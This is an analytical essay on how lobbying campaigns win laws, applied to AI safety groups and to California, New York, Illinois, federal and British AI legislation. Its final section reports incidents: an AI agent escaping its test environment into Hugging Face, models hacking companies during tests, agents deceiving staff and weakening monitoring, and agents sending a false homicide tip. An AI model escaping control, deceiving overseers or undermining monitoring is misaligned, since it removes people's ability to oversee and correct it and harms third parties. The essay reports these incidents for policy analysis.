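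A large advantage in resources seems to help defenders of existing policy more than reformers. Policy changed on only one of the seven issues where defenders had far more resources, and on five of the 12 where reformers did. That second rate, 42 per cent, is almost the same as the 41 per cent for all 98 issues, so the advantage had no obvious benefit for reformers. The researchers nevertheless take these results as a sign that the richer side tends to win when the imbalance is large. In their statistical model, which takes other factors into account, a reforming side with a strong resource advantage had a 32 per cent chance of some change within two years, compared with 17 per cent for one at a disadvantage. There was no significant effect after four years.

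The president's position mattered much more. The table uses the study's counts of significant change after four years. The middle row is the total minus the other two rows, assuming no issue belongs in both.

| Position of the president's administration | Issues | Significant change within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Actively supported change | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Not an active participant | 68 | 16 (24%) |
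| Actively defended existing policy | 18 | 3 (17%) |

Presidents probably choose fights they expect to win, so these figures overstate how much difference their support makes. But one of the study's cases shows how a president's support can help a weak group. ACT UP, an AIDS activist organisation with no lobbyists and apparently no paid staff, wanted African countries to be able to use cheap generic versions of patented AIDS drugs. The American drug industry opposed a provision for this in a trade bill, and Congress dropped it. President Clinton then introduced it by executive order.

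Attention may matter as well. The researchers divided the issues into four groups by how much attention the press and officials gave them. Policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues in the two most prominent groups (56 per cent) and on 21 of the other 64 (33 per cent). This fits Kingdon's model, but the evidence is weak. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship when they tested all four groups, and journalists may write more about a law because it looks likely to pass.

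Random selection has limits too, because an issue could enter the sample only if an organisation was already lobbying on it. According to a Cato Institute review, the book argues that the issues of the poor are absent from the congressional agenda, and a sample of lobbying can't include campaigns that nobody could afford to start. The study also covers only one country over a few years. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the 98 issues to check whether the original winners are still the winners.

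### Studies that find more influence

The political scientist Martin Gilens compared the positions of leading US interest groups with what the government later did, and found that policy tended to follow those positions. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that this is compatible with Baumgartner's result, because a few well-established organisations can have influence even though the money on each side of a dispute mostly cancels out. That would be discouraging for small expert groups, which are rarely among those organisations.

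*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, which examines three US state legislatures, cites several studies in which lobbying changed how politicians behaved. One is a field experiment by Daniel Bergan (2009). Advocacy groups emailed randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators in support of a smoke-free workplace bill, and those legislators were more likely to vote for it than those who weren't emailed. Because the recipients were chosen at random, their existing views can't explain the difference. But adding a few votes on one bill achieves much less than passing a new national law.

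The political scientist Christine Mahoney asked lobbyists in Washington how much of their goal they had achieved. cainhillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* summarises her figures, which come from only 65 American cases. Lobbyists reported complete success 60 per cent of the time on narrow issues, 33 per cent on issues affecting a large sector, and 7 per cent on those affecting the whole system. Forty per cent reported achieving everything they wanted when the press had published nothing about an issue, but none did when it had published more than 50 stories. Of those defending existing policy, 81 per cent reported at least some success, compared with 41 per cent of those seeking change.

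These numbers don't necessarily contradict the idea that publicity helps reformers, because Mahoney counted complete victories, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues measured whether policy changed. A prominent issue may be more likely to produce a law but less likely to produce exactly the law one group wanted, because more people take part in writing it. The atomic scientists' experience fits this pattern. If the pattern holds, an expert group with a small technical request may do better pursuing it quietly in an ordinary year than waiting for a disaster.

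Lobbyists rated their own success in this research, and they may have overrated it or redefined their aims afterwards. With so few cases, a figure such as 7 per cent could rest on one or two people's answers.

### Why famous successes mislead

Suppose 100 groups campaign for new laws. Eighty prepare carefully and 20 do not, but preparation makes no difference, so one in ten of each kind wins. That gives eight prepared winners and two unprepared ones. A historian who studies only the ten winners will find that 80 per cent of them prepared, and may conclude that preparation caused their success, because the study leaves out the 72 groups that prepared just as carefully and lost.

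The mistake is easy to make even when nobody hides the failures. Winning groups celebrate anniversaries, give interviews and keep their papers, while losing groups close their offices and their members find other work. A journalist looking for an example of good lobbying will naturally choose a campaign that passed a law. Baumgartner and colleagues began their study because so much writing about lobbying relied on "captivating examples" of this kind.

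Comparing winners with losers would help, but only if researchers limited the effect of hindsight. After Sandy Hook, critics already knew the result when they listed the campaigners' mistakes. If six more senators had voted yes, the same decisions might have looked clever. Researchers can reduce this bias by recording what each group does before anyone knows who will win, or by choosing cases for a reason unrelated to the outcome, as Baumgartner and colleagues did with lobbying reports and Luca and colleagues did with mass shootings. Birkland's comparison of disasters partly reduced the bias.

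Success is as hard to define as it is to count. The atomic scientists won civilian control but not international control. Britain's handgun campaigners got almost everything they asked for, although many of them had not been campaigners before the shooting. The American gun control groups failed in 2013 and partly succeeded in 2022. Someone who wanted to show that expert campaigns work could count three successes in these events, while a sceptic could count one.

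### What success rate the evidence supports

Nobody has measured how often small expert coalitions win laws, because no complete list of them exists that includes the short-lived ones. The best available substitute is the random sample of 98 issues, of which 27 saw significant change within four years. Allowing for sampling error, the share of all American issues of that period that changed this much within four years was probably between 20 and 37 per cent.

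That figure is too high for a small group acting without the government's support. When the president's administration took no active part, the figure was 24 per cent, and the winners included large companies and members of Congress. On 22 of the 98 issues, groups wanted conflicting changes, so at least one of them must have been disappointed even when a law passed. Mahoney's figures also suggest that the broad reforms expert coalitions tend to want are harder to win than narrow ones. A reasonable estimate of a small group's chance of winning a major national law is 5 to 25 per cent over four years. The upper end comes from data, but the lower end is a judgement about how much to subtract for these difficulties.

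With active support from a president or prime minister, the chance of success might be about one in two. The American figure is eight out of 12 issues, but with so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent. Presidents also lose, as they did after Sandy Hook and with the pandemic plans. Government support probably helps more in a parliamentary system such as Britain's, where the government usually controls the votes.

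None of these rates is measured per policy window, because researchers have sampled issues and events but not windows. The Australian record gives only a rough idea, with one national agreement for the 14 mass shootings that Alpers and Ghazarian counted. Most of those shootings never opened a national window, so the rate per window must have been higher, but how much higher depends on which shootings we count as having opened one.

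A group that keeps working gets more than one chance. If it had a 10 per cent chance of winning in each four-year period, it would have a 27 per cent chance of winning at least once in 12 years. If it had a 25 per cent chance in each period, the figure would be 58 per cent. This assumes that the periods are independent, but a group that has failed twice is more likely than average to be working on a hard problem, so its chances the third time are probably lower.

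## What small AI safety groups have won and lost

Groups that lobby for AI safety laws are only a few years old, so their failures are still easy to find. They want governments to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI systems, because they think these models could escape human control or help people make weapons and carry out large cyberattacks. Such groups have helped to pass laws in California and New York, which Congress has so far failed to override. Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law of the kind they want.

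### Five groups and how they work

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, as a network of American student volunteers. She found it hard to turn their enthusiasm into laws, so Encode became a small professional group, with three employees in 2025. It brings together organisations that have their own reasons to worry about AI. The Australian gun campaign was organised in a similar way.

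The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The nonprofit is best known for a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of several leading AI companies signed in 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies both parties in Congress, and its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman. The Center for AI Policy, based in Washington, wanted Congress to require licenses and independent audits for frontier AI and to give the government emergency powers.

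ControlAI, in London, had 9 to 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on British legislatures. They brief politicians one at a time and ask each to sign a public statement.

All five have depended on grants and donations. American donors get no tax deduction for gifts to a group whose main work is lobbying, and many foundations can't make such gifts, so a handful of funders can decide whether a group survives. Companies can pay for lobbying out of revenue. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024.

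### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, drafted a model law and endorsed about a dozen bills. Three congressional offices had accepted its proposed changes to their draft legislation, and one of those changes gave a planned safety office more powers. A former employee concedes that nobody really knows how much difference this work made.

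The same employee blames both the centre and its funders. The centre hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue its aims, and two of the founding team left early. The employee estimates that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding went to advocacy. Funders considered it risky because a clumsy campaign can make an issue partisan or lock in a bad law.

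The employee at first mostly blamed funders, but gave the centre's mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew how funders made decisions. The revised account is believable because a former employee had reason to play down the centre's mistakes, and because other advocacy groups raised money in the same period.

The centre may also have closed too early to show what it could do. If windows opened once every five years on average, a group that lasted two years would have a 33 per cent chance of seeing at least one. In June 2026 two members of the House, one from each party, released a draft bill that relied on independent auditors, as the centre's model law had. By then the centre had no staff to help with the text.

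### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In California, an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill by helping a legislator develop it and then lobbying for it. This is a recognised form of the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were among the sponsors of SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but Anthropic said after it was amended that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

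Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, which until then had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing centre. Encode sponsored this bill too, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

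| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train | The same number of calculations, with the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Write one, follow it and publish it |
| Dangerous models | No release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
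| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest fines | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

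SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. SB 53 leaves the decision to release with the company, provided that it publishes its safety framework and keeps to it. The fines are also much smaller. For a model that used $200 million of computing in training, a first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $20 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework.

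The expert panel's authority was enough to get transparency into law, but not audits. An early version of SB 53 required annual audits, with the results going to the state's attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law left them out, although independent evaluation was one of the panel's main recommendations, as Sen. Jerry McNerney later pointed out when promoting his own bill on the subject.

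Revanur says that having more safety specialists in the SB 53 negotiations allowed Encode to get the law to cover models that companies use internally. This matters because a company's most capable model may be one it has not released.

Encode also came under pressure from OpenAI, which subpoenaed its general counsel in 2025. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. The story spread widely online and brought Encode more attention than it had ever had. Revanur condemned the tactic but kept her criticism measured, because she expected to meet OpenAI's lobbyists in negotiations in every state where Encode worked.

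### Whether the first defeat made the later law possible

Revanur argues that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed. In her account, the first bill made legislators familiar with the subject, gave Encode a working relationship with Wiener's office, and taught its allies to work together. It also caught Newsom's attention, which led him to set up the expert group whose recommendations became the core of SB 53.

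The dates support the last part of her argument. Newsom announced the expert group on the day he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener expanded SB 53 within weeks of the group's final report. Without SB 1047, Newsom might not have asked for a report.

SB 53 uses the same size threshold as SB 1047, so it did not fully address Newsom's objection to judging models by size. The main difference was that SB 53 required much less. Revanur says many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Wiener might have passed a bill like SB 53 in 2024 if he had started with one. New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in 2025 without an earlier defeat, although the bill's authors could learn from California.

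Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened a policy window that safety advocates used too early. They asked for rules on dangers that did not yet exist, so the drawbacks were immediate and the benefits lay in the future. When some of the predicted dangers did not appear on time, officials became less likely to believe later warnings. Opponents of SB 1047 also got to know one another while fighting it, and Leicht expected them to be more effective next time. He thought advocates should have concentrated on building up government AI safety institutes, which met far less resistance.

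Leicht's forecast was wrong about California, where SB 53 passed within a year. It was more accurate about Washington, where companies and investors pressed Congress to override state laws and funded new super PACs. Politics affected the institutes too. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one, removing "safety" from its title. He admits that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, because advocates might then get no later chance.

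SB 1047 failed but probably helped SB 53, mainly by prompting the expert report. That doesn't make losing a good strategy. Bob Brown lost twice on gun control in Tasmania, and the state still lacked strong gun laws when the Port Arthur massacre happened.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, and Encode campaigned for it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

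Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of its text with language from California's law. The amendments removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and created an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

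Revanur credits the determination of Bores and Gounardes and counts the act among Encode's victories. She is less specific about what Encode added to its text than she is about SB 53. She argues that the law also matters more widely because it gives another well-resourced state some experience of regulating AI, which that state could use quickly if Congress does not act.

In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which largely copies California's law but goes further by requiring the biggest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see any material it reasonably needs, and reports on whether the company has complied with the law, where and why it has departed from it, and how good its internal controls are. State officials can read the full report, and the company must publish a summary. Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign the bill, and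 by September a congresswoman's office was counting Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The audit can show that a company ignored its own safety framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The company also chooses the auditor.

Revanur cites Illinois as evidence that each state's law makes the next state's easier to pass, because governments prefer to follow an established example. The similarity of the two texts supports this. But OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed SB 315, and their support is better documented than any small group's work in Illinois. Large developers may have accepted an annual audit because they already had safety staff and could afford it.

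### California's laws on AI auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organisations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state AI laws. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take on an audit in which they have a financial interest.

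Even a nonprofit expert group can stand to gain from its own proposal. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813. The 2025 version would have protected companies against lawsuits for injuries and property damage caused by AI that a private certifier had approved. Fathom hoped to become one of those certifiers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill.

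By July 2026 the bill had dropped the protection, and an audit would be relevant in a lawsuit but would not settle it. The bill also created a seven-member commission to write standards. Encode would support the bill only if the legislature could appoint a meaningful share of the members, so the bill's author agreed to give each house one appointment. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not understand every industry that uses AI.

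The final law puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge, and neither McNerney's summary nor the lawyers' guide on Mondaq mentions a commission. If the commission was removed, Encode's amendment lost its value. The bill then passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

OpenAI supported both laws, Xinhua reports, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that they created a separate Californian regime. Anthropic had called in June for mandatory independent evaluation of advanced AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this to aircraft testing and wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models.

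Neither Californian law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that the state's rules for auditors don't oblige companies to get an audit. Illinois does require frontier developers to hire an auditor, but it has no similar system for approving auditors.

Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to move the opening of the register from 2029 to 2027. (Mondaq gives both May and December as the deadline.) He also asked for expert recommendations by mid-November on placing verifiers inside AI companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could check.

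### Federal preemption

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, could undo most of this. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The vote makes opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. Supporters of the ban had been negotiating a compromise the day before, and when that compromise collapsed, they voted to remove the ban too.

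The alliance against preemption extended well beyond the AI safety groups. It included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, conservative family organisations, and mothers whose children had died after using AI companions. Hollywood actors and Nashville singers joined because they feared companies would copy their voices. Revanur believes many of these people would not have found one another without coordination by Encode and similar groups. That is plausible, though a governor or a famous singer can reach a senator without help.

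Companies, trade associations and the White House disagreed about what they could offer in exchange for preemption. The safety groups also had the advantage of defending existing laws, which is usually easier than passing new ones.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to sue states over these laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that a president has no authority to cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

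Pressure can work even if the legal argument is weak. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on frontier AI. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. In May, Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

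In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the draft bill that relied on independent auditors. It would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress extended it. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the ban in court to get state measures struck down.

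In July, Obernolte and Trahan put the draft's safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to review by licensed verification organisations. States could not add new duties in those areas. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill, which uses the kind of independent verification Fathom had promoted in California. The bill would also override state laws that other small groups had worked for.

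Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November 2026 elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a "floor", so that state laws would survive if they gave more protection than the federal law. For example, if federal law required an audit every six months, a state could require one every three months, but a state law requiring only one a year would be preempted.

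In early December Trahan had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will hold about 60 per cent of House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and far more to override a Trump veto.

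The state laws stand for now. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that neither Butler nor Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

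ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work, held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them with politicians rather than only their staff. About 42 per cent of the briefings were for members of the House of Commons, 35 per cent for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

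ControlAI asks politicians to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction, warns that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. More than 100 politicians had signed it by February 2026, although several MPs and staff members had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

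García Martínez says the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. The number then grew steadily to about 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. In January 2026, members of the Lords raised the threat from superintelligence in two debates, one of them on an international moratorium.

Personal meetings seem to have worked far better for ControlAI than mass emails. About half of the politicians who did not already support its campaign signed after a meeting. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. These figures come from ControlAI, which presumably chose to meet politicians who were more willing than average to listen.

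The campaign also led to an amendment to the government's cyber security bill, which Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward on 18 March 2026 and ControlAI helped draft. It would allow a minister to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment. The Commons had not considered it when an evaluation of the campaign came out in June.

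### Comparing ControlAI with eight other campaigns

lgonza, writing with a co-author, compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its outreach was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. The evaluation recommends giving ControlAI more money.

The evaluators had a stake in that conclusion. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and some of whose founders are ControlAI staff. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on a draft. The evaluators disclosed all this and invited criticism, and their figures are detailed enough for readers to test the conclusion.

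Only some of the eight campaigns are closely comparable. One collected pledges from local councillors and another from voters. Three of the others counted signatures from members of the Westminster Parliament and gave enough detail to calculate a yearly rate. Each rate in the table is the campaign's total divided by its length. ControlAI's rate is based on the assumption that half of its 93 Westminster supporters were MPs, because lgonza describes the split between the two houses as almost equal.

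| Campaign | Length | Politicians a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI looks fast when the count includes the Lords and the devolved legislatures, but among MPs it was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. If the campaign began in September 2024, as García Martínez says, rather than that December, its rate falls to about 75 politicians a year, including about 28 MPs.

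lgonza has a reasonable reply, which is that ControlAI had a harder task. Most people in Parliament already knew about climate change and Europe when those campaigns started, while few had thought about superintelligence. The Big Ask also counted signatures on an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that costs an MP very little to sign. About three people doing this work in Britain was a small team by any standard. The evaluation therefore supports the claim that ControlAI was efficient better than the claim that it was unusually fast.

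The evaluation compares ControlAI with well-known, relatively successful campaigns, which makes it harder for ControlAI to look good. But because the sample favors successful campaigns, the evaluation can't show how often signatures lead to laws.

What the government does seems to matter more than the number of supporters a campaign has in Parliament, even when the campaign succeeds. The Big Ask won the support of 64 per cent of MPs, the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. Zero Hour has far more supporters in Westminster than ControlAI, but its bill has not become law. The People's Pledge got its referendum in 2016, after a prime minister under pressure from his own party had promised one.

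About 47 MPs back ControlAI, roughly 7 per cent of the Commons. The group has briefed the prime minister's office, but its access is mostly to politicians outside the government, and the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

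Signing the statement also commits a politician to very little. The statement calls for binding regulation, while ControlAI now wants a ban on developing superintelligence, and a politician could support one without the other. Signing also doesn't oblige anyone to work on a bill. The shutdown amendment had 11 co-sponsors, so fewer than a quarter of the MPs who signed the statement co-sponsored it.

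## Whether an AI safety lobby can follow the same sequence

In July 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks without a person directing each step) that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Within days, members of Congress introduced three bills on frontier AI. By early December neither house had passed any of them, although six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump and voters had elected a Congress whose new leaders promised to act.

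These five months are the best test so far of whether AI safety groups can follow the five stages.

### Several drafts but no agreed demand

The safety groups' allies in Congress had prepared. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo two outside audits a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agent was responsible, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release, so his staff had presumably started writing it earlier. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act followed two days later.

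But supporters of regulation wanted different things. The table compares five proposals, using WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), and Lau, Frame and colleagues' account of a leaked Anthropic draft in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

| Proposal | Main demand | Who could stop a model |
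|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Published safety information, incident reports and outside audits | The commerce secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Developers must be able to stop or shut down their systems | The Department of Homeland Security |
| AI Emergency Button Act (John Kennedy) | A kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States | The company |
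| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar) | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a freeze on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules | The new department, which would have to approve every release of an advanced model |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would report imminent risks within 72 hours | A federal court, if there is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

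The people who build AI systems disagree too. In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios about debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether the companies could safely release future models. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reports that some of them think the problem is technical and fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

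Safety groups also attacked a proposal from Anthropic, the company closest to them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the draft could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under current law. The draft would have overridden California's SB 53, which Encode had helped pass. Anthropic replied that it would change that part and reconsider the risk thresholds.

Most of these people could accept a short list of measures. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside auditing had support from both the large developers and the safety advocates. In Australia, campaigners got rival parties to sign a statement of four such points within a day. No AI group had done the same with members of Congress by December, so a politician who wanted to seem active could choose the weakest of several bills.

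The demand for a ban may still help the more modest bills by making audits look moderate, but only if the people who want a ban also back the audits when a vote comes.

One of the bills also did not fit the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Kill Switch Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test, and the agent used a model that OpenAI had not released. An opponent could therefore raise the objection that American senators heard after Sandy Hook, that the bill would not have prevented the harm. The sponsors could fix this with a few words, which an outside group that had read the bill closely could suggest.

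### Incidents without deaths

More incidents followed the one at Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In September, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed further cases, some involving US and Australian government websites. In October OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and had weakened its monitoring systems. Anthropic's agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent a false tip about a homicide in Philadelphia.

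Nobody is known to have died in any of these incidents, but a focusing event does not require deaths. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The spill itself killed no people, but Congress passed an oil spill law within 17 months, after failing for more than a decade to agree on one. No member voted against it in the final roll calls.

Television viewers could see the oil on the beaches and the dead birds. An AI agent that enters a database leaves no comparable images, and most people would struggle to say what harm it did. The AI incidents had plenty of news coverage and many groups speaking about them, but little visible damage, another factor in Birkland's model.

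The news also emerged less suddenly than news of a massacre or an earthquake. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own agent as responsible five days later. Companies that investigate themselves can choose when to publish and what to describe, so they have more time to prepare a response than the Australian gun lobby did. But a series of disclosures over four months kept the subject in the news, whereas Downs would have expected attention to fade.

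The incidents changed what politicians were willing to say. On 13 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush a law, and the next day Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Fifteen days later Trump signed an accord that committed AI companies to outside audits. Other pressures in those two weeks included the approaching elections and an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. But the essay followed the incidents, and the incidents are the most likely reason so many politicians were discussing AI safety at all.

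The opening then closed because the House had only the week of 14 September left before it went home for the election campaign. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Kennedy told them that a full AI bill would be impossible before the elections, and probably in the session after them too.

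The incidents were therefore a weak focusing event. They produced bills, press coverage and a voluntary agreement, but did not frighten enough politicians into changing the timetable. In Australia, by contrast, ministers met twelve days after Port Arthur because Howard made them.

### What followed, from the accord to the new Congress

Two senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip debate if no member objects. On 16 September Kennedy asked for consent to advance his kill switch bill. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause more delay (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A Republican objection also blocked Warner's bill at the end of the month (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep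 pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

By the morning of 29 September, bipartisan talks in the Senate had also stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump signed the accord later that day with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The accord came too late to have caused the stall, but it gave senators a reason not to revive the talks.

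Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) lists:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the safeguards work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports of problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. The accord did say that it might make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

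The accord adopted the safety groups' most widely accepted demand, outside audits, but left out the legal duty. A signed agreement with pictures from the White House could also help end the political opening by persuading people that the problem was fixed.

The executive branch continued its own measures. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards. Later in the month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

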